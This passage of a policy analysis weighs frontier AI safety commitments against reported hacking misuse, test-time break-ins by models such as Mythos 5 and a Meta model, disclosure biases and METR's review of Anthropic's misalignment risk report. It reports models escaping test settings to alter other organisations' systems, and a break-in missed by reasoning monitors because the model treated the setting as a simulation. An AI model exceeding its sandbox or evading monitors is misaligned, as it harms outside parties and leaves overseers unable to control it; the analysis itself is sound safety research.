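| Russian-speaking criminal | Gemini | Yes |
| Tool for getting past two-step logins | Not named | Unknown |
| Theft of thousands of credentials | An unnamed coding chatbot | Unknown |
| Break-in at an Argentine healthcare organisation, reported by CrowdStrike | Not named | Unknown |
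| The rise reported by the NCSC | Open models and resold access | Unknown mixture |

So people misuse both signatories' and outsiders' models, and the evidence does not show which they misuse more. Even a longer list of publicly known cases might mislead, because it would probably understate the misuse of open-weight models. A developer can monitor what customers do with a model on its own servers, which is how Anthropic came to publish *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), about hackers who had used Claude. Nobody can monitor a model running on an attacker's own computer in the same way.

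### Why signatories' incidents are easier to see

The test break-ins are subject to a similar bias. Anthropic said in its first announcement that the two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. If Anthropic had not searched its records, the public might never have heard of those incidents.

The number of reported incidents depends on three things:

Reported incidents = actual incidents × share found × share disclosed

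Suppose a signatory has four incidents, and finds and publishes all of them. An outsider has 20, finds five and publishes one. Judged by published incidents, the outsider looks four times as safe, but it had five times as many incidents. These numbers are invented, and the real ones for outsiders are unknown.

A developer that runs fewer tests is also likely to have fewer incidents. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in 47,000. At that rate, a developer that ran 5,000 such tests would have about a 90% chance of having no incidents, even if it was careless about everything else.

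The four companies with known break-ins are also the four that scored highest in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, and the four that took part in the outside assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. If incident counts measured carelessness, the index's ranking would be almost backwards. It seems more likely that these companies look harder for break-ins, let more outsiders look, and have models that are better at breaking in.

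After Meta's confirmation, CPO Magazine reported that some people suspect the opposite bias, that companies announce break-ins because the stories attract attention and make their models look powerful. The desire for publicity cannot be the whole explanation, because Google waited about seven weeks after Irregular's notifications and commented publicly only once a newspaper had the story.

Public databases add their own errors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps an AI incident monitor that relies on news reports. The monitor has two entries for what appears to be the same Meta break-in, so anyone counting entries would count it twice. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) says the model altered another company's systems, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says no damage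 occurred.

None of this proves that outsiders have had more incidents. Their silence is poor evidence either way, as it was with the American cable operators who had never reported a breach of the advertising limits.

### METR's review of Anthropic

A developer may avoid a catastrophe because it takes good precautions or because its models cannot yet cause one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, drew on both grounds to rate the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. It argued, among other things, that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment.

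In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

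In the reach formula's terms, METR thought the risk was low mainly because *h*, the harm expected without precautions, was still low. A safety commitment is supposed to raise *c*, the share of that harm a developer prevents, so the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of whether the commitments work. If *h* grows as models improve, precautions that are adequate now may no longer be enough.

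Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But Anthropic's own experiments support the reviewers' doubts about monitoring. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the reasoning led them to classify the setting as a simulation. Newer monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught it.

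There are signs that limited ability will not provide reassurance for long. METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the danger that models might greatly speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by then.

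Anthropic scored highest in the Future of Life Institute's index. If it cannot yet show an outside reviewer that its models are safe for reasons other than limited ability, a lower-scoring developer's signature should not reassure anyone much.

### Who needs the commitments, on this evidence

If frontier developers are the firms that most need a commitment, the commitments of 2023 to 2026 reach most of them, at least in the United States. The test break-ins confirm that these companies' models can do damage, so it is wrong to assume that this kind of danger comes mainly from firms that refuse to sign.

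The commitments reached the developers involved but did not prevent the break-ins. They may have helped to reveal the incidents, but Anthropic says it began its search because of OpenAI's disclosure. The law would not have required companies to disclose most of these cases either, since California's reporting duty covers a model's escape only if someone dies or is hurt.

If the least careful firms most need a commitment, coverage is uneven, because the lowest scorers in the index include both Seoul signatories and outsiders. The incidents do little to show which of these firms are more dangerous, because careless developers are the least likely to search 141,006 test runs for problems, so their incidents may go unnoticed.

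The commitments are least effective if the developers who most need them are those whose models attackers use. Even if DeepSeek signed tomorrow and tested every future model thoroughly, attackers would still have the older models they have already downloaded. They would also keep any open-weight models they had downloaded from signatories. When attackers use stolen or resold access instead, the developer can still cancel the keys and block the requests, so its promises can have some effect after release. No frontier commitment covers the people who write and share tools such as Artex, which the NCSC says account for much of the attackers' gain in speed.

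### How far open-weight models trail

Even perfect safeguards on the strongest closed models protect the public from a given hacking ability only until an open-weight model has it too. The research group Epoch AI estimated this lag at about a year in 2024 and, using a different method, at about three months on average in 2025. Both figures come from general measures of ability and predate the models of 2026, so the lag in hacking could be longer or shorter. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3 in August because it thought the model was so good at finding security flaws, which suggests that the lag is not very long.

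Suppose a certain level of hacking ability stays useful to attackers for three years. If open-weight models reach that level three months after closed models, the closed models' safeguards can keep it from attackers for about 8% of that time. With a one-year lag, they can do so for a third of it. After the lag, how far the commitments address this hazard depends on whether the open-weight developer has signed them and on what it does before release.

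A short delay can still help, because developers can give defenders early access to a strong model, and software makers can find and fix flaws before attackers have a similar one. But many organisations leave known flaws open for years, and the NCSC found that these were the flaws attackers were exploiting. And if older models are good enough for many attackers, as the CrowdStrike analyst's comments suggest, delaying their access to the newest ones by a few months won't stop them.
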